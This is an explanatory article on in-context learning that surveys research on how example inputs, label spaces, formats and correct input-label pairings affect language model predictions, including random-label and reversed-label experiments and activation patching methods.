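# What the inputs and outputs of in-context examples tell a language model

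## What example inputs and outputs can tell a model, and how this is tested

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The term comes from the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. *In-Context Learning, In Context*, The Gradient's overview of the research that followed, describes the typical use. The prompt contains a few translations, corrected words or finished sums, followed by a new item, which the model translates, corrects or solves in the same way.

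Training on labelled examples normally adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the labels. In-context learning does not change the weights, so the examples can help only through what the model computes while it processes the prompt. They might help through their inputs, their outputs, or the pairing of each input with its output. These effects are hard to separate because the inputs and outputs appear together in the prompt and the model mixes them internally.

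A prompt with three examples might look like this:

```
The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. -> negative
A warm, funny film with a perfect cast. -> positive
Two hours I will never get back. -> negative
I left the cinema smiling. ->
```

Each of the first three lines is a demonstration. The review to the left of the arrow is its input, and the word to the right is its output. Outputs that come from a small fixed set, as these do, are usually called labels, and the set (positive, negative) is the label space. The input-label mapping is the rule that determines which label belongs to which review. The arrows and line breaks are separators. The last line contains the query, a new input for which the model has to supply the output.

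A reader can learn much from this prompt without checking whether each label matches its review. The sentences are about films, and the answers are single lower-case words of praise or blame. A Stanford AI Lab post compares a prompt with sentiment labels for financial news to one with topic labels for general news. The subject matter of the sentences, the vocabulary of the answers, the layout and the mapping from inputs to labels can all help a model identify the task, and scrambling the labels removes only the mapping.

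### Evidence from inputs and evidence from labels

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, supplied a way to put numbers on this. They start from pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. On their assumption every document has a hidden concept behind it, such as "short biography", which typically runs from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Good prediction requires inferring that concept from the opening sentences. A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with German and Mahatma Gandhi with Indian, and then breaks off after Marie Curie, calls for the same inference, and GPT-3 duly rates "Polish" most likely. With "task" in place of their "concept", the prediction is an average over tasks:

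```
p(output | prompt) = Σ over tasks  p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)
```

As demonstrations accumulate, p(task | prompt) piles up on one task, and the model's answer becomes the answer for that task.

How fast it piles up depends on the demonstrations. Under a given task, an input x with output y has probability p(x | task) × p(y | x, task). Xie and colleagues show that the separators make the demonstrations roughly independent of one another once the task is fixed, with a bounded error for each. For two candidate tasks A and B and a set D of demonstrations, the log odds then split into a sum:

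```
log [p(A | D) / p(B | D)]  =  log [p(A) / p(B)]                        prior
                            + Σ log [p(xᵢ | A) / p(xᵢ | B)]            input evidence
                            + Σ log [p(yᵢ | xᵢ, A) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, B)]    output evidence
```

If task B never produces a certain label for any input, an example with that label is strong evidence against B, even if task A would give that input a different label.

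This example uses invented numbers and three tasks: sentiment (A); reversed sentiment (A'), in which praise is labeled "negative"; and topic (B), in which the answers are words like "sport" or "film". Film reviews are common in sentiment tasks, reversed or not, and rarer in topic tasks, which draw on all sorts of text.

| Probability of | A: sentiment | A': reversed | B: topic |
|---|---|---|---|
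| a film review as input | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| the correct sentiment label | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| the wrong sentiment label | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.001 |

Each review favours A over B by a factor of 10, so four reviews together favour it by 10⁴, whatever their labels. A correct label favours A over B by 0.95/0.001, or 950. A wrong label still favours A, by 50, because "positive" and "negative" are both unlikely answers to a question about topic. The reviews don't help distinguish A from A', but each label favours one of them over the other by a factor of 19.

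| Four demonstrations | Inputs, A against B | Labels, A against B | Labels, A against A' |
|---|---|---|---|
| four correct labels | 10⁴ | about 8 × 10¹¹ | 19⁴ = 130,321 |
| two correct, two wrong | 10⁴ | about 2 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| four wrong labels | 10⁴ | about 6 × 10⁶ | 1/130,321 |

Correct labels let a model tell a task from the same task with its labels reversed, but the model hardly needs them to tell the task from other tasks. Even when all four labels are wrong, the topic task remains a very unlikely explanation of the examples.

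The prior matters most in the middle row. If A and A' are equally likely at the start, two correct and two wrong labels leave them equally likely, and the model can only guess the sentiment of a new review. But ordinary text contains far more ordinary sentiment than reversed sentiment. With a prior of 1,000 to 1 for A, the model labels a new favourable review "positive" with probability 0.949 after the same four demonstrations, almost the same as if every label had been correct. This is the Bayesian interpretation of the 2022 finding that random labels reduce many models' accuracy only slightly. Four reversed labels would be enough to outweigh this prior (130,321 against 1,000), but two would not (361 against 1,000).

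Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a general version of this result in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. The probability of the prompt under any other task, relative to the true one, shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, even when the labels are flipped at random. The proof requires the tasks to be distinct enough, meaning that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is large. This divergence is the average gap between the log-probabilities that two tasks give to one demonstration. A task and its reversal never meet this condition because they differ only in a one-token label. Their divergence is therefore at most log(1/c), where c is the minimum probability the proof assumes for any token, and the condition requires more than eight times that. The theorem therefore doesn't cover telling a task from its reversal, which is also where random labels do their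 damage in the toy example.

A correct output gives information about the mapping only where the candidate mappings produce different outputs. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests the pairing of inputs and outputs in isolation, with addition, subtraction and multiplication of whole numbers modulo 17 as the candidate tasks. All three turn the input (0, 0) into 0, so that example cannot distinguish them, however often it appears. The three answers all differ for 242 of the 289 possible inputs, and when demonstrations came from that set, the evidence for the true task grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

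Inputs contribute more when they are longer or more distinctive. The factor of 10 per review above is modest. Xie and colleagues prove that the error falls as each example gets longer, even when some rival tasks are too similar to rule out. They also trained small models on an artificial language with five concepts, and these models improved with both longer examples and more examples.

Example inputs can also mislead a model about the task. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one example of English-to-Korean translation, using the question "What is the color of apple?", and then gave it the question "What is the color of banana?" Instead of translating the second question, the model answered it, saying in Korean that bananas are yellow. Lin and Lee think the same thing caused a dip in GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, a sentence-completion benchmark,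 from 76.2% with no demonstration to 72.5% with one. Accuracy was 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues had attributed such dips to the distracting layout of the prompt.

Lin and Lee also derive the split exactly, for a simplified setting in which each task is a noisy linear function and similar tasks form groups. A group's weight after k demonstrations is its prior weight times a factor for the inputs times a factor for the labels given the inputs, up to a normalising constant. The input factor covers k + 1 inputs, including the query. In the film example, a fifth review as the query would favour sentiment over topic by another factor of 10. Unlike the choice among A, A' and B, their analysis also allows the tasks themselves to shift towards the examples, so that with enough demonstrations the model acquires a function it did not have before. Researchers call this task learning, as opposed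 to task recognition, in which the model identifies a task it learned in pretraining.

None of this shows that language models carry out Bayesian inference. Xie and colleagues assume that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (chains of unseen states that emit the words) and that the model fits this text perfectly. In their experiments, in-context learning failed on concepts absent from the training data. The Gradient reports two further objections. Gabriel Poesia noted that a Bayesian predictor may reach the lowest possible error, but a model that reaches it isn't necessarily Bayesian. Ferenc Huszár found the assumptions about how the prompt's task relates to the training mixture very strong. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites more direct evidence against the account, from work showing that language models violate the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy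 when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, if such a learner adds examples drawn from its own predictions to the prompt, its forecast should not drift on average.

The account is still in use, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a version of it to large practical models. Interpreting experiments requires only the weaker claim that the three terms cover every source of evidence about the task, whether or not the learner is Bayesian.

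### What each position in the prompt can hold

Where that evidence ends up inside the model is a separate matter, and it depends on the architecture. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to use an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. The model keeps one vector for each token position and updates all of them layer by layer. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation, or simply the model's state there. Each layer adds something to the existing vector and leaves the rest in place, and this running total is the residual stream. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) writes the update in a form equivalent to this:

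```
new state at i  =  old state at i  +  attention(states at positions 1 to i)  +  MLP(position i only)
```

The MLP is a small neural network that works on each position separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has a number of attention heads, and each head multiplies the state at every position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head compares i's query with the keys of all positions up to i, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. The key thus governs whether a position gets read, and the value governs what the head copies from it. (This attention query is a different thing from the query at the end of the prompt: every position has one in every head.)

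The state at position i depends only on tokens up to i, which matters a great deal for experiments on demonstrations. In the first line of the film prompt, the state at "flat" cannot contain anything about "negative", because the label comes later. Changing the label to "positive" therefore leaves every activation on that review unchanged. The state at "negative" can include the review's content, because the whole review comes before it and attention can carry that content forward. By the third line, the output position has access to three reviews and three labels. The reviews in the second and third lines also have access to earlier labels, but not to their own.

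The model cannot detect which label goes with a review until it reaches the output position. In terms of the log odds, it could evaluate p(x | task) while processing the input, but it cannot evaluate p(y | x, task) until the output arrives.

The model's state at an output word such as "negative" can hold a summary of the preceding sentence as well as the word itself. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that the state at a label token holds both the label's identity and the class of the preceding sentence. An experiment that moves such a state from one prompt to another therefore also moves information from the input, even though it involves no input position. So a finding that the output positions carry the task does not mean that the output words alone carry it.

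### Editing the prompt and intervening on activations

Researchers have two ways to test what the examples contribute. The first is to edit the text and count the model's correct answers. They might assign labels at random, reverse them, or replace the inputs with unrelated sentences. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works on commercial models that are available only through an interface. But one edit tends to change several things at once. For example, replacing the labels with random English words removes both the label space and the mapping from inputs to labels. Editing the text also doesn't show where in the model the information is located.

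The alternative is to change activations directly. The standard technique is activation patching, and its simplest form involves three runs of the model. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two landmarks:

1. In the source run the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researchers save its activations.
2. In the target run it processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". This is the baseline.
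3. In the patched run it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position the saved Eiffel Tower activation overwrites the model's own. The computation then continues as normal.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the patched activation carried enough information about the landmark to shift the answer. If the answer stays at "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts was elsewhere, or enough of it was to keep the answer unchanged. The patch can affect only higher layers, at the same position and at later ones.

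The choice of source prompt determines what the patch tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from an Italian prompt about the same building would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, while patching from a prompt about the Louvre would locate where it stores the landmark. Patching can't locate anything the two prompts share.

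For in-context learning, the two prompts demonstrate different tasks, such as putting a word in capitals in one and repeating it in the other, and the patch covers positions in the demonstrations. The transfer rate is the share of patched runs in which the model performs the source task. A finer measure is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of its competitor, measured in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of its competitor. Heimersheim and Nanda trust such log differences more than accuracy, which changes only when the model's answer flips.

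Patching can also test a specific claim about what an activation contains. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this in a small transformer, where each task is a table of transition probabilities between states. The experiment saves the output of one attention layer on sequence A and inserts it while the model processes sequence B. It then compares the model's predictions with those calculated from the table inferred from A and the current state in B. If the saved vector contains only the task, the two sets of predictions should agree.

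Ablation overwrites an activation with zeros, an average over many prompts, or noise. This removes all the information at that position, including the fact that the text is in English. Inserting an activation from a corrupted prompt is more precise because it changes only the features that differ between the corrupted and clean prompts.

An activation is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting it into a run that lacks the behaviour produces it, and necessary if removing it from a normal run destroys the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that neither property implies the other. In the first, the output needs both component A and component B. Breaking either one ruins the output, but restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't recover it, so each is necessary but not sufficient. In the second, either component is enough to produce the output. Each is therefore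 sufficient but not necessary, since the output survives when only one is broken.

Demonstrations of the same task overlap in what they convey, so testing them individually can be misleading. If a model followed the majority of three demonstrations, for example, no single one would be sufficient or necessary, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

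Probing is weaker evidence than either. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations at a given position to predict some property, such as which task the prompt demonstrates. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded at that position, but not that the model uses it there. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) probed a model with 3 billion parameters at the last token of the final demonstration. Their probe identified the right one of eight tasks every time, yet transplanting the activation from that position never transferred the task, and replacing it with zeros or noise did not harm the answers.

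## Replacing correct labels with random ones

The simplest way to test whether a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels is to randomize the labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the inputs of the demonstrations but replaced each label with one drawn at random from the allowed set. The models did only slightly worse than with correct labels. Few people expected this, because a classifier trained in the ordinary way on random labels would learn nothing useful.

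The experiments used six language models: GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), MetaICL, GPT-J (6 billion), two of Meta's fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion), and GPT-3 (175 billion). MetaICL is GPT-2 Large with extra training in answering from demonstrations, on datasets other than the test ones. The tests covered 16 classification datasets, for tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and 10 multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, and the researchers repeated each run with five random draws of demonstrations. Because of limited resources, they tested GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model on only six datasets, with three draws. Classification scores are macro-F1, an average over classes that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Multiple-choice scores are accuracy.

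Each model answered in two ways. In direct scoring, the model processes the demonstrations and the query, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. Channel scoring swaps the roles of input and output. Each demonstration puts its label before its input, the prompt ends with a candidate label, and the score is the probability of the query text after that label. With the film reviews from the previous section:

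```
direct:   p("positive" | review → label, ..., "I left the cinema smiling.")
channel:  p("I left the cinema smiling." | label → review, ..., "positive")
```

The model computes the score once for "positive" and once for "negative", and the label with the higher score is chosen. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model would choose the same label under direct and channel scoring if both labels were equally likely beforehand. Real models can differ because direct scoring requires them to predict the label, while channel scoring requires them to predict the input. The order of the text also matters. In a channel prompt, each label comes before its review, so the states at the review's positions can hold information about the label it was given. This is impossible in a direct prompt, where the label comes after the review.

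In most cases, correct demonstrations clearly beat no demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL lost at most 0.9 points. The gap between correct and random labels was about as small with hand-written templates as with the bare layout used elsewhere. It stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points as the number of demonstrations changed, except for a 4.4-point gap with only four. Adding more than eight demonstrations barely helped with either kind of label. Min and colleagues suspect that extra examples mainly help with the mapping from inputs to labels, and that a handful is enough to convey the kind of input, the possible answers and the layout.

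In a two-label task, about eight of the sixteen random labels will be correct by chance. A further experiment on nine of the datasets therefore used only wrong labels, with channel scoring for classification and direct scoring for multiple choice. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, though it still did better than with no demonstrations.

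This is more surprising than the random-label result. When a task has two labels, making all of them wrong is the same as reversing them, and sixteen reversed labels are strong evidence for a reversed task. In the toy example of the previous section, four were enough to outweigh a prior of 1,000 to 1. These models either gave reversed tasks a far lower prior than that, or got much less out of each label than an ideal learner would. (Larger models turned out to follow reversed labels more readily.)

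### Inputs, label space and format

If correct pairs contribute so little, the benefit must come from something else in the examples. Min and colleagues considered four aspects of the examples and removed them in different combinations: the input-label mapping, the distribution of the input text (the kind of text it is), the label space, and the format (each input comes with a label). The sentences in the table come from their illustration, which uses financial news.

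| Version | One demonstration | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| correct labels | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. → neutral | everything |
| random labels | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. → negative | inputs, label space, format |
| out-of-domain inputs | Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition. → neutral | label space, format |
| random English words | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. → wave | inputs, format |
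| inputs only | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | inputs |
| labels only | neutral | label space |

Prompts with out-of-domain sentences and prompts with random English words as labels both lack the correct pairing of inputs and labels, so the fair baseline for each is the prompt with random labels. Any further drop in performance is due only to the change of inputs in the first case and the change of label space in the second.

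Replacing the example inputs with sentences of similar length from a separate news corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points for GPT-J with either scoring method and for MetaICL with channel scoring. In multiple choice, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse with these out-of-domain sentences than with no demonstrations. The example inputs therefore mattered much more in these experiments than whether they were paired with the correct labels. Min and colleagues think that in-domain inputs make the task more like ordinary language modelling, where a text usually continues much as it began. The log odds in the previous section suggest that unrelated sentences also hurt performance because they remove the input evidence for the task and may even favour another one.

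Demonstrations can work poorly even when their inputs resemble the query. In another variant, all sixteen inputs were copies of the query, each with a random label, and performance was much worse than with most other kinds of demonstration. Min and colleagues think the repeated sentence starts to act as part of the separator between examples.

The effect of the label space depended on the scoring method. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for direct models and 0 to 2 for channel models. A direct model has to produce the label, so seeing the possible labels helps, whereas a channel model is given each candidate label and has to produce the input. Direct models' scores fell even in multiple choice, where every question has its own options. Min and colleagues suggest that these options still have a recognisable style, such as the tendency in one science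 dataset for them to be objects like bolts and screws.

Prompts with only inputs or only labels did about as well as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Pairing each input or label with unrelated text restored most of the benefit. Direct MetaICL retained 95% of the gain from demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice when the prompt paired random labels with sentences from an unrelated corpus. Channel models retained 75% to 87% when the prompt paired real inputs with random English words. A list of pairs shows the model that a label should follow the query, which a list of labels alone doesn't show.

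MetaICL shows the clearest split between inputs and outputs. With direct scoring, the choice of input text had almost no effect on its performance, and with channel scoring, the choice of label words had almost none. Min and colleagues conclude that a model more easily exploits the kind of text it has to generate than the kind it only conditions on. This makes it hard to say which side of an example conveys the task, because the answer depends on which side the model has to produce, even with the same weights and examples. The split was weaker in GPT-J, which needed suitable inputs as well as the right label words with direct scoring.

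### How much the effect varies between datasets

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) objected in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that averages over many datasets hide large effects in some of them. They reran the experiment on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and proposed two measures.

Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels in the prompt:

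```
accuracy  =  β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of labels that are correct)
```

A sensitivity β₁ of 0.3 means that accuracy falls by 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, so it is 30 points lower with all labels wrong than with all labels correct. Yoo and colleagues found an overall sensitivity of up to 0.309 across the 17 datasets. The sensitivity for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

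Their other measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, is the share of the benefit of demonstrations that disappears when the labels are random:

```
ratio  =  (correct labels − random labels) / (correct labels − no demonstrations)
```

On TREC, a dataset that sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for, GPT-J's accuracy was 21.60% with no demonstrations, 49.24% with correct labels and 28.08% with random ones. Correctly labeled demonstrations added 27.64 points, and random labels removed 21.16 of them, so the ratio is 21.16/27.64, or 0.77. Yoo and colleagues set negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. The table gives accuracies from their results, in percent, and the ratios calculated from them. "Shuffled" means that the correct labels are rearranged among the examples in the prompt, so each label is as frequent as before.

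| Dataset, model | None | Correct | Random | Shuffled | All wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, GPT-J | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 30.4 | 17.9 | 0.77 |
| film reviews (SST-2), GPT-NeoX | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 70.7 | 0.24 |
| film reviews (SST-2), GPT-J | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 49.4 | 1 |
| financial news, GPT-J | 29.6 | 71.0 | 20.2 | 44.8 | 18.3 | 1 |
| medical question pairs, GPT-J | 49.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 44.9 | 0.40 |
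| hate speech, GPT-J | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 | 14.0 | 0 |

In the two rows for film reviews, GPT-NeoX and GPT-J are almost equally accurate with correct labels, but random labels lower GPT-NeoX's accuracy by 3 points and GPT-J's by 37. This leaves GPT-J far less accurate than with no demonstrations. Some of these figures are noisy. For example, GPT-J's accuracy with shuffled labels on film reviews has a standard deviation of 18 points over the five draws.

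The hate speech row is weak evidence that correct labels matter, even though GPT-J's score drops by more than 66 points from all correct to all wrong labels. About nine in ten of the test posts have the same label, and with no demonstrations GPT-J scores exactly the same as a program that always answers with that label. If most examples carry the common label, making them all wrong fills the prompt with rare labels, and the model's answers shift towards those. Shuffling the labels breaks their pairing with the posts but keeps their frequencies, and GPT-J was *more* accurate with shuffled labels than with correct ones. The ratio also fails here because correct demonstrations did worse than none, so the denominator is negative and the ratio becomes 0 for a dataset with one of the largest drops.

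To address the problem of label frequencies, Yoo and colleagues reran several imbalanced datasets with balanced demonstrations. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. Min and colleagues had seen a milder effect of label frequencies. When they drew the random labels in the dataset's true proportions, the drop in performance for channel GPT-J shrank from 5.0 points to 3.5. The shuffled column is therefore the better measure of the mapping's effect, which is still large in some rows. Mismatching the labels while keeping their frequencies unchanged lowered GPT-J's score by 26 points on both film reviews and financial news.

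The choice of scoring method explains part of the disagreement between the two groups. Min and colleagues used channel scoring for most of their follow-up classification tests, and Yoo and colleagues found that it lowers sensitivity. On financial news, the largest gap Min and colleagues report is nearly 14 F1 points, for GPT-J. With direct scoring, Yoo and colleagues measured a gap of 36 F1 points for the same model and dataset, although their set-up also differed in smaller details.

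A minimal template gives only the review and its label, while a verbose one first asks whether the review is positive or negative. Verbose templates lowered both measures without lowering accuracy, as one would expect if the question gives the model information about the task that it would otherwise have to get from the examples. Calibration, which corrects for a model's bias towards certain label words, also made models less sensitive to wrong labels. More demonstrations made models more sensitive and more accurate.

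Yoo and colleagues compared five models with 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters on six datasets. Sensitivity generally rose with model size up to GPT-J's 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, while accuracy with correct labels kept rising. They had expected larger models to be less sensitive because they have more prior knowledge to rely on.

### Demonstrations that resemble the query

Both groups drew their demonstrations at random. In practice, people often choose examples that resemble the query, because these work better. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing examples across 15 models from the GPT and OPT families. Picking the examples closest in meaning to the query worked best by a wide margin. With such examples, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a higher average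 classification score than GPT-NeoX had with random ones.

When Margatina and colleagues attached random labels to similar inputs, performance fell substantially on almost all the datasets they tested. This suggests that the advantage of using similar examples depends on the mapping from inputs to labels. One exception was RTE, where the model has to decide whether or not one sentence follows from another. Performance on RTE may have had little room to fall, since GPT-J reached only 53.7% with correct labels in the experiments of Yoo and colleagues, and the task has just two possible answers.

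In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) had found the same pattern with GPT-J on three sets of product and business reviews. They proposed that it comes from a "copying effect", in which a model tends to repeat the label of the demonstration that most resembles the query. In their example, the query says that a music player may be cool but is "not worth the price", and one demonstration says that a player is not worth any price. GPT-J gave the same label as that demonstration, whether it was "great" or "terrible".

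One test of how often models copy a demonstration's label put the query itself among the demonstrations. GPT-J gave the label shown with the query 90.8% of the time when that label was correct and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. In a two-label task, the second figure means that it answered only 26.1% of cases correctly. GPT-NeoX copied more often, at 94.2% and 81.7%. This copying may also help explain why Min and colleagues got such poor results from demonstrations that all repeated the query with random labels, since the sixteen exact matches would support conflicting answers.

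A wrong label does much more damage when its review closely resembles the query. Copying therefore doesn't fit the idea that demonstrations only identify a task, since a wrong label would then do the same damage on any review of the same kind, however similar to the query. The original experiment could have missed this effect because a random draw of sixteen examples seldom includes a close match.

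Lyu and colleagues also showed that the earlier result still holds when copying is limited. They built demonstrations without labelled data by giving random labels to sentences from a large text collection. When they used the sentences most similar to the query, channel GPT-J averaged 58.5% on six datasets, below its 61.0% with no demonstrations. They then replaced each sentence with its neighbour in the source text, which is on a similar subject but less close to the query, and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". The average rose to 65.8%, compared with 67.9% for sixteen real examples with correct labels. The right kind of input and the right kind of answer thus produced most of the benefit of real examples, even though the labels were assigned at random.

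### Whether models ignore the mapping

The measurements support the claim that correct input-label pairs were unnecessary for most of the average benefit of demonstrations on these datasets. Min and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, writing that their result "strongly suggests" that models do not rely on the input-label mapping in the demonstrations.

The average loss of 2.6 points over 16 datasets seems to be unevenly spread. Min and colleagues found small gaps on most datasets and larger ones on financial news and a few hate speech datasets. The average alone doesn't show this spread, since it would be about the same if three datasets lost 14 points each and the other thirteen lost none.

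Some of the small gaps also come from models that could hardly do the task. If a model is already guessing, random labels can't make it less accurate. In the table above, GPT-J got 50.9% of medical question pairs right with correct labels and 50.4% with random ones, so we can't tell from these results whether it used the mapping. Min and colleagues acknowledge that with direct scoring GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model did no better than chance on many classification datasets, and they gave these results less weight. Yoo and colleagues found that the datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1 were the ones on which models struggled to do the task at all.

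A harder problem remains even where models do well. Most of these tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, are familiar from pretraining. The Bayesian learner in the previous section takes every label into account, yet an even mix of right and wrong labels barely changes its answer on such a task. A model that ignored the pairing altogether would behave in the same way, so random labels on a familiar task can't tell the two apart. (Circuit tracing in Gemma-2 later suggested a mechanism for this robustness in one task.)

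To distinguish learning a mapping from the examples from already knowing it through pretraining, an experiment needs tasks whose mapping the model cannot already know, or labels that all contradict what it knows. Min and colleagues accept much of this. They told reviewers that they expected their finding to hold only where the model had already learned something of the mapping in pretraining, and they note that artificial tasks may depend more on correct labels. They also left out tasks with free-form answers, such as translation. Replacing a translation with a random sentence would change what the outputs look like as well as make them wrong, so the experiment would no longer isolate the mapping.

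All these results come from models released between 2019 and 2022, most of which weren't trained to follow instructions. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how current models compare. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested commercial classification models, which estimate how likely each of several listed answers is for a given text. The prompts contained labelled examples similar to the query. When 30% of the labels in the pool of examples were wrong but plausible, accuracy fell by 7.0 points for one model, Jev, and by an average of 12.6 points for six others. Four of those six then did worse than with no examples.

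A wrong label both removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for a wrong one. Bodner also tested these effects separately, starting from prompts with three correctly labelled examples and either deleting some of them or giving them wrong labels. The wrong labels lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than the deletions did. If Jev had used the examples only for their topic and layout, keeping an example with the wrong label should have been at least as good as deleting it. In a related test on easy items, giving wrong labels to one, two or all three examples lowered accuracy by 2.9, 11.4 and 38.2 points, so a single wrong label did little harm when the other two were correct.

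Newer models also depend less on the inputs, at least when the prompt states the task. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 film-review demonstrations and an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis, then replaced some or all of the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." This had little or no visible effect on Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5, two recent families of open models, and only a mild effect on older models. Because the instruction stated the task, the models no longer needed the reviews to identify it.

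Other changes to the inputs greatly reduced some models' accuracy, even with correct labels. Qiu and colleagues edited reviews to flip their sentiment, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" before praise for a film, and updated the labels to match. When all 32 demonstrations were edited this way, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models were almost unaffected. Qiu and colleagues think that smaller models treat the reversal as part of the task and apply it to reviews that contain no negation.

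## Reversing labels, inventing them, or repeating one label

When a model already knows the task, random labels are a weak test of whether it uses the input-label pairing. Reversed and invented labels are stronger tests because a model that uses the pairing will answer differently from one that ignores it. The table shows this for a film-review prompt whose query is a favourable review.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Answer if the model ignores the pairing | Answer if it follows the pairing |
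|---|---|---|
| random | positive | probably positive, with less confidence |
| reversed | positive | negative |
| invented: "foo" for bad reviews, "bar" for good ones | "foo" or "bar" by chance | "bar" |

### Model size and reversed labels

Wei and colleagues (2023) ran both of the stronger tests in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They tested three model families from OpenAI (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex), Google's PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, PaLM after instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions). They put 16 demonstrations per class in each prompt and used 100 test items from each of seven datasets.

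The reversal test flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels but scored answers against the true labels, so the accuracy of a model that fully adopted the reversed rule would fall towards 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all flipped, and PaLM fell as low as 31%. Even the largest version of GPT-3 dropped only to chance, and Flan-PaLM never went clearly below it.

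Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" hurt small models much more than large ones. On the sentence-pair task RTE, the two smaller PaLM models were near chance and the largest was well above it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the abilities to follow reversed labels and to learn invented ones both emerge as models get larger.

The evidence that model size matters is weaker than this suggests. Wei and colleagues count the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaved like the small ones. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, and differences in training could explain the contrast between the two. PaLM gives a cleaner comparison, since its three versions share their training data. Falling to chance also shows that the labels had a substantial effect, since the model goes from getting most items right to getting half of them right.

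*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the reversal test with 16 demonstrations and found the same trend with model size, both with and without instruction tuning.

Instruction tuning had opposite effects on the two tests. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but the Flan models were worse at following reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training models on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, which largely restored their ability to follow reversed labels even though the training contained none. How strongly a model relies on a label's usual meaning therefore depends on its training as well as its size.

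### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used random and invented labels to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They define recognition as the use of the inputs and the labels without the information about which belongs to which:

```
p(answer | query, input-label pairs)  =  p(answer | query, inputs, labels)
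```

A model that only recognises tasks would thus give the same answer however the labels were rearranged.

Pan and colleagues measured recognition by assigning the ordinary labels at random. They measured learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removing any wording that described the task. Even "0" is associated with "negative" in pretraining text, so they reassigned the replacement labels to classes at random for every prompt. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets.

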